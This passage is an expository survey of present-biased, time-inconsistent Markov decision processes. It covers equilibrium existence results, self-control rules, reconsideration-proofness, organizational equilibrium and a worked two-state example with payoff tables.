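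It is not enough for p to be atomless. Aleksei Lyapunov proved that, for finitely many atomless distributions, one can always divide the states into two parts so that each distribution gives both parts the intended probabilities. But here each combination of state and action can have its own distribution, and the theorem fails for infinitely many distributions.

There is also a conceptual objection. If y affects neither rewards nor transitions, a rule that depends on it is not Markov by Maskin and Tirole's 2001 definition, which excludes anything irrelevant to payoffs from the state. The deterministic equilibrium is then the randomised one with y as a public randomising device. The objection does not apply if y affects rewards, as it does in many models that economists estimate from data. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example,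 gives each option's payoff its own independent shock and proves that a stationary equilibrium exists.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved that, without such noise but under somewhat stronger conditions on the densities, for any ε > 0 there is a deterministic rule such that no self can gain more than ε by departing from it. The rule may change with the date. They obtained it by grouping together states with almost the same rewards and transition densities, which leaves a process with only countably many states.

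### What was still open

In 2021, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak listed the savings model without shocks as an open problem, though earlier papers had covered special cases. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) solved it for a single stock of wealth in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*. They proved that a deterministic stationary equilibrium exists if utility is continuous, increasing and strictly concave, and output increases continuously with investment.

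In their equilibrium, a self that is indifferent between two amounts saves the larger one. Earlier selves prefer this, as in the example with assets of 0.288, and it ensures that they have a best choice. In the 2020 paper, ties didn't matter because the shocks were atomless, so the rule could have a self save the smaller amount.

The tie-break works because, under β-δ weights, earlier selves agree on what a later self should do when it is indifferent. With other discount functions, such as true hyperbolic discounting, two earlier selves can prefer different tie-breaks, and an equilibrium may not exist without shocks. Balbus and his co-authors proved existence for these discount functions with atomless shocks.

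Their theorem for models without shocks doesn't cover all the problems on the 2021 list. One it leaves out is a growth model in which productivity is random and depends on its past level, while output and consumption exactly determine the next capital stock. The state then consists of productivity and capital, and capital has no density. The model has an explicit solution with log utility, capital that lasts one period and productivity shocks that are independent over time. In that solution, each self consumes the same share of output as in the growth model without shocks.

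Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also studied an investor who chooses how much to consume and how to divide the rest between a safe and a risky asset. When utility is a power of consumption, with an exponent between 0 and 1, they found an equilibrium in which the investor puts the same share of savings in the risky asset as an exponential discounter but consumes a larger share of wealth. For other utility functions, both shares may depend on wealth, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak had no general existence proof. They showed that a randomised equilibrium exists if returns have a continuous density, the investor cannot consume everything, and the investor must always hold some of the risky asset. Without the last two conditions, the investor could make next period's wealth certain, so it would have no density.

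## 1996 to the present: plans with memory and stricter tests

The existence theorems guarantee an equilibrium, but not a good one. In the growth model with log utility, each self saves 17.6% of output, although every self would gain if all saved 28%. The owner of the goose may sell it only because they expect their later selves to sell. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for better equilibria, proposed stricter tests for them, or rejected the idea of a game between selves.

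### Rules that a lapse can break

A trigger strategy is a plan with memory. Each self does its part as long as the earlier selves have done theirs, and a lapse sets off a worse pattern of behaviour. For example, the Markov restriction excluded the growth-model rule of saving 28% until a self lapses and 17.6% from then on. Lapsing would cause a self a loss equivalent to more than a quarter of today's consumption, so no self lapses. The threat of falling back to 17.6% can sustain any constant share from 17.6% to 40%, including the 30% that an exponential discounter would save.

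The psychologist George Ainslie had described people who control themselves in much this way. They adopt a personal rule, such as always going to bed early, and treat one late night as the start of many. In *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) modelled such rules as subgame-perfect equilibria of the game between selves. Their β-δ consumer earns a fixed return on a single asset and has a credit limit that keeps wealth, including future income, above a positive minimum. The consumer's plans can depend on all its past choices.

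A rule is easier to keep if breaking it has bad consequences, so Bernheim and colleagues looked for the worst behaviour that could credibly follow a lapse. They found that the next self goes on the largest binge that can be part of an equilibrium, and later selves then return, exactly or nearly, to the best equilibrium. Of two plans that a self values equally, the one with more consumption now has the lower continuation value, so the binge punishes the previous self for its lapse even though the self that binges enjoys it.

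The growth model also has plans like this. Suppose each self saves 30%, except that a self whose predecessor deviated from the plan saves only 10%, after which saving returns to 30%. A self due to save 30% would lose the equivalent of 5% of today's consumption by deviating, and a self due to save 10% would lose 7%. With the same capital, a self would rather be the one that saves 10%.

Their main result concerns consumers who can build up savings from some levels of wealth but not from others. For these consumers, there is a level of wealth below which every equilibrium leads down to the minimum, and a level above which some equilibrium lets wealth grow without bound. Roughly, a consumer near the minimum has little left to lose, so the threat of a binge is too weak to keep it to any rule. The full proof is harder, because the worst punishment can suddenly become milder as wealth rises. In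 one of their examples, the return is 30%, δ = 0.8 and β = 0.4. By Cao and Werning's threshold, this consumer would need a return of 62.5% to save in a Markov equilibrium, so it can save at 30% only because its plans have memory.

The outcome depends on the ratio of wealth to the minimum. Easier credit lowers the minimum, which lifts some consumers out of the trap because a lapse could now leave them worse off, but the others sink further into debt. An account that locks money away raises the minimum. It protects savings that the consumer would otherwise have spent, but it can weaken the personal rules of someone who was managing without it. Bernheim and colleagues offer this as a reason why few people in rich countries seem to want commitment devices, and suggest accounts that lock savings only until the saver reaches a target. They derived these predictions from theorems and simulations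 and did not test them on consumers.

One objection is that people die, and a rule unravels backwards from a known last date, as keeping the goose did. Bernheim and colleagues reply that the same objection applies to every game modeled without a last date, and that game theorists have found ways around it. For example, the rule can survive if selves ignore very small gains, or if the chance of another period shrinks but never reaches zero.

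It is harder to explain why the agent would carry out the punishment. If a lapse means saving 17.6% forever, all the later selves would rather forgive it and go back to 28%. The binge is more credible, because the self that carries it out enjoys it. In the supplement to their paper, Bernheim and colleagues draw a further argument from Ainslie's example of a man who has a rule about shining his shoes. He can change the rule, but not just before the shoes are due, because that would count as breaking it. If selves can likewise revise only what happens from the next period on, they have nothing to improve after a binge, because the best plan already follows it. If they could also revise the present, they would drop the binge in the growth model, because the self due to save 10% could save 17.6% instead, and if its successors still saved 30%, they would all be better off.

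A defender of Markov equilibrium can also object that a theory allowing any saving share from 17.6% to 40% predicts very little. The punishments also violate Maskin and Tirole's principle that players let bygones be bygones. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a single binge is simpler than the Markov equilibria of their own model, which tend to have several jumps. The wide range of saving shares also matters less for their question of how much self-control is possible.

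The defender could also adopt the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's reading of Ainslie, in which a lapse is evidence about how the person will behave in future. The lapse then changes the person's beliefs, and because beliefs can be part of the state, even a Markov strategy can respond to it.

### Would the agent stick to a worse plan?

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, asked whether an agent would go through with a bad plan when a better equilibrium was available. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out Kocherlakota's test in two steps. A subgame-perfect strategy is weakly reconsideration-proof if the self whose turn it is gets the same payoff after every history. It is strongly reconsideration-proof if, in addition, no other weakly reconsideration-proof strategy gives a higher payoff. The first step is needed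 because a self with a low payoff after one history could act as if a history with a higher payoff had occurred.

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each self picks a number between 0 and 1. A period's payoff is that period's number minus the next one, and selves discount future payoffs at a constant rate, so each self wants to pick a high number and have its successors pick low ones. The first self's favorite plan is to pick 1 and have all the others pick 0. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can support this plan if, after any departure from it, each self copies its predecessor's number. But the second self gets 0 from the plan, and could restart it with itself as the first self. If every self did so, they would all pick 1 and get 0. Under Kocherlakota's test, the best possible payoff is 0, and always copying the previous number is one strategy that passes.

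The trigger strategies for the growth model fail, even if one ignores differences in capital. Selves that save 17.6% after a lapse do worse than selves that save 28%, so they would abandon the punishment. The binge plan also fails, because a self due to save 30% would rather binge. It could act as if its predecessor had lapsed, and so could every later self.

A weaker test, revision-proofness, rejects a plan only if a self can propose a change that later selves would also accept. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argued that consistent planning needs a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and proposed a single concept that covers both one person's plans and agreements that several people might renegotiate. Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, require a strategy to withstand joint deviations by several selves, so a self can replace the plan only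 if its successors benefit too. This rules out any path that the selves can sustain only by threatening an outcome worse for all of them than another available path.

The weaker test excludes few outcomes. Ales and Sleet showed that, in an important class of games, many subgame-perfect paths, and sometimes all of them, are revision-proof if what follows a lapse is chosen carefully. With β-δ weights and linear utility, every subgame-perfect path that is better than the Markov equilibrium passes the test. The test therefore rules out certain threats, but often not the behaviour they supported.

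Both tests assume that a self can move its successors to a different plan by reconsidering. A defender of Markov equilibrium can deny this. In the selling equilibrium for the goose, for example, reconsidering does not stop the next self from selling. Kocherlakota's test is still an objection to Markov equilibrium, though. If one ignores differences in capital, saving 17.6% gives every self the same payoff after every history, so it passes the first step. It fails the second because other strategies that also give every self the same payoff make that payoff higher.

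### Building up slowly

Kocherlakota's test doesn't carry over directly to models with capital, because a self with more capital can usually get a higher payoff whatever the plan. Nozawa proposed comparing payoffs separately at each level of capital and requiring an equilibrium to be undominated at every level. But according to *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2018), often no equilibrium passes this test, including in the log-utility growth model.

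Bassetto and colleagues found a way round this for some models. In the growth model, a self's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on its capital and another that depends only on the shares of output that it and its successors save. They apply their tests to the second part, which they call the action payoff. A plan is an organizational equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

1. No restarting: the action payoff never falls from one self to the next, so no self would rather be in an earlier one's place.
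2. No delay: the first self cannot gain by saving whatever suits it and leaving the next self to start the plan.
3. Optimality: no other plan that meets the first two conditions gives the first self a higher action payoff.

The table applies these conditions to the growth model with β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and θ = 1/3. Gains are measured in action payoff relative to the Markov equilibrium and expressed as a percentage of today's consumption.

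| Plan | First self's gain | Second self's gain | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves 17.6% | 0% | 0% | optimality |
| The first saves 17.6%, the rest 30% | 34% | 28% | no restarting |
| Everyone saves 28% | 28% | 28% | no delay |
| Saving starts at 22.1% and rises towards 28% | 28% | 28% | none |

The second plan is the one a committed agent would choose. It fails because the second self would rather restart it, and so would also save 17.6%. The third plan fails because the first self could save 17.6% and gain another 3.6% of today's consumption if the next self were going to start saving 28% anyway.

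The last plan deals with this by starting with a low saving rate, 22.1% at date 0, and raising it to 23.4% at date 1, 24.1% at date 2 and 26.2% at date 10. A self gains nothing by waiting for its successor to begin, because the successor would save only 22.1%. Each self saves more than would suit it best, but in return the next self saves even more. After any lapse, saving restarts at 22.1%. Bassetto and colleagues later used the theory to explain why governments have been slow to adopt climate policies.

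The plan is not a Markov rule, and a defender of Markov equilibrium can ask why selves should pay attention to the record of past saving. In the online appendix to the published version, Bassetto and colleagues answer with a game in which selves can hide the record or start a new one. Once selves are able to keep records, there is an equilibrium in which they always do so, provided that the plan meets the no-delay condition. Before that, a self can influence its successors only through the capital it leaves. The defender can reply that Markov equilibrium is the right concept for agents in that position, who have no reliable record of what they did before. A more practical limitation is that the payoff has to separate in this way, which it doesn't in most decision processes. For those, Bassetto and colleagues suggest using a similar model in which it does.

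### Choosing the best equilibrium

Strotz's consistent planning requires the agent to choose the best plan among those it would follow, whereas subgame perfection requires only that it would follow the plan. Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, argued for working backwards from the last date, keeping at each step the plan the current self likes best among those later selves are willing to follow. They proved that this produces a strategy in a new class of finite-horizon problems with changing preferences.

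The two approaches differ when there are ties. In the toy process with 6 on offer in W, any probability of waiting is part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The recursive approach has the indifferent self wait, because the self in B prefers that. The self in B can then move to W, which is worth 4.8, rather than take the 4.5.

One reason for the self in W to care what an earlier self wanted is that they are the same person. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, derived consistent planning without a game between selves, using assumptions about one individual's preferences over decision trees. His result is for people whose attitude to uncertainty makes them change their minds. A defender of Markov equilibrium can also accept the tie-break, which Balbus and his co-authors used to prove that an equilibrium exists in the savings model without shocks. But the tie-break offers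 little help with the goose, where there is no last date to start from and no self is indifferent in either of the deterministic equilibria.

Huang and Zhou (2018), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, found a case in which one equilibrium is best even without a last date. Their agent watches a random process and decides when to stop it and collect a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a set of states in which to stop. It is an equilibrium if stopping is at least as good as continuing in every state inside the set, and strictly worse in every state outside it. An equilibrium is optimal if, in every state, the current self gets at least as much from it as from any other equilibrium. Huang and Zhou proved that exactly one optimal equilibrium exists if the reward and the transition probabilities meet some continuity conditions and the weight on a reward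 i + j periods ahead is at least the product of the weights for i and j periods. The β-δ weights meet the condition on weights, since βδⁱ × βδʲ is never more than βδⁱ⁺ʲ.

In their example, stopping is worth 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The process moves from the first state to the second with probability one half each period, and stays there. Let β = 7/12 and δ = 0.95. If later selves would stop in either state, continuing from the first state is worth 0.83, so the current self stops. If they would wait for the second state, continuing is worth 1.06, so the current self waits too. Both are equilibria, and waiting is the optimal one.

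The proof starts with two equilibria and has the agent stop only in states where it would stop under both. In a state where it would stop under the first but not the second, the agent now continues, because under the second the self in that state prefers to continue. Earlier selves agree, since they discount the further wait by δ alone, without the extra β. Stopping less often is therefore at least as good for every self. If the result is not an equilibrium, repeated best replies lead to one that is at least as good. In the optimal equilibrium, the agent stops only in states where it would stop under every equilibrium.

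Which equilibrium is optimal depends on how ties are broken. Huang and Zhou have an indifferent self stop, whereas the recursive tie-break has it continue. Under their rule, the self in W takes the 6, and the self in B gets 4.5 instead of 4.8. The theorem also covers only stopping problems. A defender of Markov equilibrium can add that, even when a best equilibrium exists, a self that expects its successors to stop still does best to stop. The agent may therefore end up in a different equilibrium from the one the theorem identifies for an adviser to recommend.

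### One agent instead of many selves

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the game. His resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted that plan, so in the toy process it waits in W for the 15, as it decided in B. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* explains the drawback of this view, which is that the value of an option depends on events that did not happen. If one agent planned in B to wait and another started in W, the first waits and the second takes the 10, even though both have the same options in W. Resolute choice can also be intractable, because the agent may have to take its whole past into account.

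Strotz thought that people could not carry out such a plan without a binding device. The self in W loses 4 by waiting, by its own valuation, so it needs a reason to wait. McClennen argues that resolute agents do better, which is true as judged from B but not from W. His argument is stronger in the growth model, where every self is better off if all of them resolutely save 28%. A defender of Markov equilibrium can accept that some people are resolute. Such people in effect have a commitment device, so the commitment plan describes them, while Markov equilibrium describes agents without one.

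In Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model, too, there is one agent instead of many selves. Its cost of resisting temptation is larger when the most tempting option available is more tempting. In a simple version, the temptation is η times the immediate reward, and the value U of a state satisfies

U(s) = maxₐ [ (1 + η) r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s'|s,a) U(s') ] − η maxₐ r(s,a).

The last term doesn't depend on U, so iteration converges to a single solution, as it does for the Bellman equation, and the equilibrium is unique.

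With δ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the agent in W compares 11 for taking the 10 with 12 for waiting, and waits. Resisting the 10 lowers its payoff by 1, so being in W is worth 11 instead of 12. In B, it would pay up to 0.8 to have the 10 removed, even though it wouldn't take the 10 anyway. A sophisticated β-δ agent would never do this, because it pays for a binding device only if the device changes its behavior. With η = 0.5, the agent compares 15 for taking the 10 with 12 for waiting, and takes the 10.

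Gul and Pesendorfer's theory and the game between selves predict the same choices if temptation is so strong that the agent always gives in, and the agent is tempted by whatever a present-biased self would want. A defender of the game can then treat it as a convenient way to calculate those choices, with β as the only extra parameter. The theories still disagree about welfare, because Gul and Pesendorfer have one agent with one ranking of outcomes, while in the game someone has to decide which self's payoff counts.

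### Agents who misjudge themselves

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin kept present bias but dropped the assumption that the agent predicts it correctly. Their partially naive agent has a present-bias factor β but believes its later selves will have a factor β̂ between β and 1. The agent is sophisticated if β̂ = β and fully naive if β̂ = 1.

In the toy process with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the agent in B expects to wait in W only if 0.8 × β̂ × 15 is more than 10, so β̂ must be above 0.83. With β̂ = 0.7, it overestimates its β but still predicts correctly that it will take the 10, so it accepts the 4.5 in B. With β̂ = 0.9, it moves to W expecting to wait, but then takes the 10.

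Misjudgment can do much more harm when the agent can keep putting something off. Suppose a chore lowers utility by 1 on the day the agent does it and raises it by 0.5 on every later day, and let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The current self values doing the chore today at 1.25 and doing it tomorrow at 1.58. An agent with β̂ = 0.8 predicts that tomorrow's self will do the chore at once, so it waits. It makes the same prediction every day and never does the chore. A sophisticated agent would rather do it today than wait more than three days.

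One objection is that this agent makes the same mistake every day and never learns. β̂ is also an extra parameter that economists must estimate or assume. A defender of Markov equilibrium can add that O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory still needs an equilibrium concept. To predict what it will do tomorrow, the agent must work out how selves with factor β̂ would behave when they anticipate each other, and then choose its best reply using β.

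## 2021: a two-state process where equilibrium and optimality part

The machine and goose examples both have stationary equilibria in which the agent never randomises. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's 2021 paper describes a two-state process, with a choice between two actions in only one state, that has no such equilibrium. The process can be solved by hand, and the solution shows exactly how far an equilibrium can fall short of an optimal policy.

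The agent has a choice only in state 1. Action *a* earns nothing and leads to state 2. Action *b* earns 2 and leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability one half each. In state 2, the agent earns 17 and returns to state 1. Choosing *b* therefore gives the agent a small immediate reward but may delay the 17. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak set β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 would always play *a*. The continuation values of this policy satisfy V(1) = 0.8 V(2) and V(2) = 17 + 0.8 V(1), so V(1) = 340/9 ≈ 37.78 and V(2) = 425/9 ≈ 47.22. Their average is 42.5, so playing *b* once in state 1 and *a* ever after would be worth 2 + 0.8 × 42.5 = 36. This is less than 37.78, so always playing *a* satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal.

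### No deterministic equilibrium

There are only two deterministic stationary policies, "always *a*" and "always *b*", and neither is a best reply to itself.

If all later selves play *a*, the current self in state 1 gets 0.4 × 425/9 ≈ 18.89 from *a* and 2 + 0.4 × 42.5 = 19 from *b*. It plays *b*, so "always *a*" is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose all later selves play *b*. Then V(1) = 2 + 0.4 V(1) + 0.4 V(2), and V(2) is still 17 + 0.8 V(1), which gives V(1) = 220/7 = 31.43 and V(2) = 295/7 = 42.14. The current self gets 118/7 = 16.86 from *a* and 117/7 = 16.71 from *b*. It plays *a*, so "always *b*" is not an equilibrium either. (Eshwar and colleagues use the same process, but their table has rounding slips. It gives 16.83 and 16.77 for these two payoffs.)

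The choice depends only on the gap between the values of the two states, V(2) − V(1). By playing *a* instead of *b*, a self gives up 2 now and raises the probability of being in state 2 next period from 0.5 to 1. The extra probability is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × the gap, so *a* is better if the gap is more than 10. The gap is 85/9 ≈ 9.44 if later selves always play *a*, and 75/7 ≈ 10.71 if they always play *b*.

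State 2 pays 17 and then leads to state 1, so the gap is 17 − 0.2 V(1). When later selves are impatient in state 1, V(1) is lower and the current self gains more by leaving. In the goose example, a self that expected its successors to be patient had a reason to be patient too, which produced several equilibria. Here, a self does better to be impatient if it expects patient successors, and patient if it expects impatient ones, so neither deterministic policy is an equilibrium.

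An agent that kept replacing its policy with the best reply to it would therefore alternate between *a* and *b* forever. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, found a similar two-step cycle in another two-state process, where the agent gets a small bonus for randomising and there is only one equilibrium.

The result does not depend on the payoff from *b* being exactly 2. There is no deterministic stationary equilibrium for any payoff between 17/9 ≈ 1.89 and 17/8 = 2.125. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak were not the first to find that randomising can be necessary. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Peeters showed in 2004 that existence requires mixed strategies when there are finitely many states.

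### Mixing half and half

Alj and Haurie's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, so it must be a randomised one. Suppose every self in state 1 plays each action with probability one half. It then earns 1 on average and moves to state 2 with probability three quarters, so

V(1) = 1 + 0.8 [0.25 V(1) + 0.75 V(2)] and V(2) = 17 + 0.8 V(1).

The solution is V(1) = 35 and V(2) = 45, a gap of 10. Action *a* gives the current self 0.4 × 45 = 18, and *b* gives 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 18. The current self is therefore indifferent, so playing each action with probability one half is a best reply, and the policy is an equilibrium.

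The self has no particular reason to choose one half, because any other probability would also give it 18. But only one half keeps other selves indifferent between *a* and *b*. If later selves played *b* more than half the time, the gap would exceed 10 and the current self would strictly prefer *a*, and if they played *b* less often, it would strictly prefer *b*.

Earlier selves prefer that a self in state 1 choose *a*. Discounted by δ alone, *a* is worth 0.8 × 45 = 36 and *b* is worth 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 34, and V(1) = 35 is the average of the two. As usual when a present-biased self is indifferent, earlier selves prefer the action with the smaller immediate reward.

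Under exponential discounting, earlier selves would be indifferent too, so the agent could replace a randomised optimal policy with a deterministic one at no loss. Here, always taking either action would change the continuation values, and the agent would no longer be indifferent.

Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, identify a case in which a present-biased agent does not need to randomise. Suppose the agent directly chooses the probabilities of moving to each state, its options form a convex set, and its reward is concave in the choice. Then every randomised equilibrium has a deterministic equivalent with the same payoffs, in which the agent takes the average of the actions it was randomising over. The two-state process has no such average action. If we add an action *c* that pays 1 and leads to state 2 with probability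 three quarters, "always *c*" gives the same continuation values, 35 and 45. Every action is then worth 18 in state 1, so "always *c*" is a deterministic equilibrium.

### How the equilibrium changes with β

The value β = 0.5 is in a range where the agent must randomise. For other values of β, *a* is better if 0.4β times the gap is more than 2, that is, if the gap is more than 5/β.

If every self plays *b* with probability p, the gap is

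V(2) − V(1) = (85 − 10p)/(9 − 2p),

which rises steadily from 85/9 at p = 0 to 75/7 at p = 1. There are three cases:

- "Always *a*" is an equilibrium if 85/9 is at least 5/β, so β must be at least 9/17, or 0.529.
- "Always *b*" is an equilibrium if 75/7 is at most 5/β, so β must be at most 7/15, or 0.467.
- In between, the self must be indifferent. Setting the gap equal to 5/β and solving for p gives p = (9 − 17β)/(2(1 − β)).

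At β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5/1 = 0.5, as before. At β = 0.48, the agent plays *b* with probability 0.81, and at β = 0.52 with probability 0.17. The equilibrium shifts smoothly from "always *b*" to "always *a*" as the agent becomes less present-biased. Because the gap rises steadily with p, each β has exactly one stationary equilibrium. Eshwar and colleagues examined the process at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, one value from each case.

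When β is at least 9/17, the agent behaves just like an exponential discounter, because a self that wants its successors to play *a* also prefers to play *a* itself. When β is below 9/17, each self wants to play *b* now and have its successors play *a*.

### What each plan is worth

The table shows what a self gets from each plan at β = 0.5. For a self in state 1, the commitment plan is to play *b* now and *a* on every later visit.

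| Plan | Self in state 1 | Self in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment plan | 19 | 289/9 = 32.11 |
| Always *a* | 170/9 = 18.89 | 289/9 = 32.11 |
| Equilibrium | 18 | 31 |
| Always *b* (naive agent) | 117/7 = 16.71 | 207/7 = 29.57 |

Every time a naive agent is in state 1, it chooses the commitment plan, expects to get 19, and plays *b*, so it ends up always playing *b*. Eshwar and colleagues point out that a self that isn't naive can end up doing the same, because it may know that its successors will be tempted but presume that they will play *a* anyway.

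The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one, but every self in both states would be better off under "always *a*" than in the equilibrium. Under "always *a*", the agent collects the 17 every second period, so it earns 8.5 per period on average, compared with 7.86 in the equilibrium and 7 for the naive agent.

"Always *a*" still fails as an equilibrium, because a single self in state 1 can gain 1/9 (about 0.11) by playing *b*. If the previous self was in state 2, this deviation lowers its payoff by 0.71, since the value it expects in state 1 falls from 37.78 to 36, but it has already acted and cannot prevent the deviation.

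Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, argues that it can be unwise to follow an equilibrium of this kind. In his continuous-time example, an agent minimizes a cost by choosing a number between −1 and 1 at every moment up to a fixed end date. The only equilibrium is to choose zero throughout, with zero cost. A plan that switches between 1 and −1, faster and faster as the end approaches, has a negative cost when evaluated at any date before the end. Zhang notes that with finitely many dates, no such plan can be better than the equilibrium at every date, because the last self already does the best it can. The two-state process has discrete dates but no last one, so every self can be better off there too.

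Zhang compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who do not trust each other both end up worse off. He objects that an agent playing against its own future selves has no reason to be uncooperative. A defender of equilibrium can reply, as with the goose, that a self's choice does not change the rule its successors follow, so *b* is better by 0.11. If a self believed that its successors would copy its choice, it would compare 18.89 with 16.71 and play *a*.

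Which plan is best also depends on which self is judging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, conclude that, without exponential discounting, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. In the two-state process, a self in state 1 ranks "*b* now, then *a*" above "always *a*", while every earlier self has the opposite ranking. However, all selves prefer both plans to the equilibrium.

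### Rules that depend on the date

The agent can do better without randomising if its rule can depend on the date. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that playing *a* in state 1 on even dates and *b* on odd dates is an equilibrium, as is the same rule with the dates swapped.

- On an *a* date, a self in state 1 gets 170/9 = 18.89 from *a* and 2827/153 = 18.48 from *b*.
- On a *b* date, a self in state 1 gets 2843/153 = 18.58 from *b* and 2762/153 = 18.05 from *a*.

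A self in state 2 gets 32.11 on a *b* date and 31.07 on an *a* date. So on every date and in both states, the self gets more than in the mixed equilibrium.

Playing *a* on an even date sends the process to state 2 on the next, odd date, and it returns to state 1 on an even date. The process never reaches state 1 on a *b* date, so the agent plays *a* forever, and the payoff on an *a* date is exactly that of "always *a*". Playing *b* on an even date would risk being in state 1 on an odd date, when the next self would also play *b*. This risk lowers the payoff of *b* from 19 to 18.48, so the self plays *a*.

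If the process starts in state 1 on a *b* date, the self plays *b*. With probability one half, the process stays in state 1, the next date is an *a* date, and the agent always plays *a* from then on. Otherwise, the process passes through state 2 and returns to state 1 on another *b* date. On average, the agent plays *b* twice before switching permanently to *a*.

Maskin and Tirole's principle that bygones are bygones is an objection to these rules, as it was to the machine's. Still, the alternating rules show that the mixed equilibrium's payoff is poor partly because the agent must follow the same rule on every date.

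Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved a general result along these lines, their theorem 5.2. It covers processes with finitely or countably many states, where rewards are bounded, each state's set of actions is compact, and rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. Every such process has a deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium, though its rule may change with the date. For a finite process, the proof goes as follows:

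1. Start with any deterministic rule f, and suppose every self follows it.
2. Let f₁ be a deterministic best reply to this plan. Let f₂ be a best reply when the next self uses f₁ and all the others use f, and so on. After n rounds, the plan is fₙ, fₙ₋₁, ..., f₁, followed by f forever. In this plan, each of the first n selves is playing a best reply to its successors.
3. There are only finitely many deterministic rules, so at least one of them comes first in infinitely many of these plans. Keep only those plans. At least one rule comes second in infinitely many of them, and so on. Continuing in this way gives a limiting plan with a rule for every date.
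4. The self at any given date plays a best reply in every plan with a large enough n. Its payoff varies continuously with the plan, because discounting makes rules for the distant future almost irrelevant. So it also plays a best reply in the limiting plan.

Unlike Alj and Haurie's proof, this one doesn't need randomised policies, but it can't guarantee a stationary equilibrium. In the two-state process, starting with f as "always *a*" gives the best replies *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* and so on. Plans with odd n start with *b* and approach one alternating equilibrium, while plans with even n start with *a* and approach the other, so the full sequence of plans does not converge.

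Backward induction from a known last date produces the same pattern, as the table for a self in state 1 shows.

| Dates left after this one | *a* is worth | *b* is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | *b* |
| 1 | 6.80 | 5.80 | *a* |
| 2 | 7.44 | 8.44 | *b* |
| 3 | 11.15 | 10.55 | *a* |
| 4 | 11.56 | 12.24 | *b* |
| 5 | 13.94 | 13.47 | *a* |

The alternation never stops. If a self facing a gap *g* plays *a*, the self before it faces a gap of 17 − 0.8*g*. If it plays *b*, the self before it faces 15 − 0.4*g*. Starting from 0, the gaps begin 0, 15, 5, 13, 6.6, 12.36. They keep alternating between values below 10, which approach 7.35, and values above 10, which approach 12.06, so no self is ever indifferent. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not a limit of finite-horizon equilibria.

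Backward induction misses the worse equilibrium here, whereas in the machine example it missed the better one, in which every self repairs. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (2019), which studies another problem with preferences that change over time, has an example where the limit of the finite-horizon equilibria is the inferior equilibrium. It also gives a four-state process that has equilibria, but none in which the stopping rule is the same on every date. For stopping problems with decreasing impatience, a class that includes the β-δ weights, repeated best replies from a suitable starting point do converge to a stationary equilibrium. This result does not cover the two-state process, because neither action ends the process.

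### Rules that depend on the past

The agent can achieve the payoff of "always *a*" from every date and state if selves respond to what earlier selves did. For example, each self in state 1 plays *a* as long as no earlier self has played *b*, and after any *b*, all later selves use the mixed equilibrium.

If a self plays *a*, it gets 18.89. If it plays *b*, its successors mix and it gets 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 18, so it plays *a*. Mixing is itself an equilibrium, so no self gains by departing from it once it has started. The threat to mix is therefore credible in the sense of subgame perfection.

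A milder punishment is enough. Suppose a self plays *b* when it should have played *a*. If the process is still in state 1, the next self plays *b* once, and then everyone returns to *a*. The lapse is then worth 18.64, less than 18.89. The self that carries out the punishment gets 19, more than it could get by playing *a*. This punishment is a small version of the binge in Bernheim and colleagues' model.

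Neither plan passes Kocherlakota's test, for the same reasons as the trigger strategy and the binge plan in the growth model.

### Which properties of an optimal policy survive

In a finite process with exponential discounting, an optimal policy attains the highest value "simultaneously at every state" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). A present-biased agent's stationary equilibrium is like such a policy in that no self, in any state, gains by changing only its own action.

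With β = 1, that property implies all the others in the table below, but with β below 1 it does not. Different equilibria may also have different values. The two-state process has only one stationary equilibrium, so it isn't an example of this, but the goose example is, and so is an inventory problem that Eshwar and colleagues solve. In their problem, a shop holds at most two items and faces random demand, and its owner has β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. They found three equilibria, in which the owner expects a payoff of about 1,040, 1,053 or 1,064 when the shop is empty.

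| Property | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Stationary equilibrium, β below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No self gains by deviating alone | always | always |
| Selves cannot all gain by deviating together | always | can fail: 18 in state 1, against 18.89 if all play *a* |
| Highest continuation value from every state | always | can fail: 35 and 45, against 37.78 and 47.22 |
| All such policies have the same value | always | can fail: the goose and the inventory problem |
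| At least one such policy is deterministic | always | can fail: the two-state process with β between 7/15 and 9/17 |

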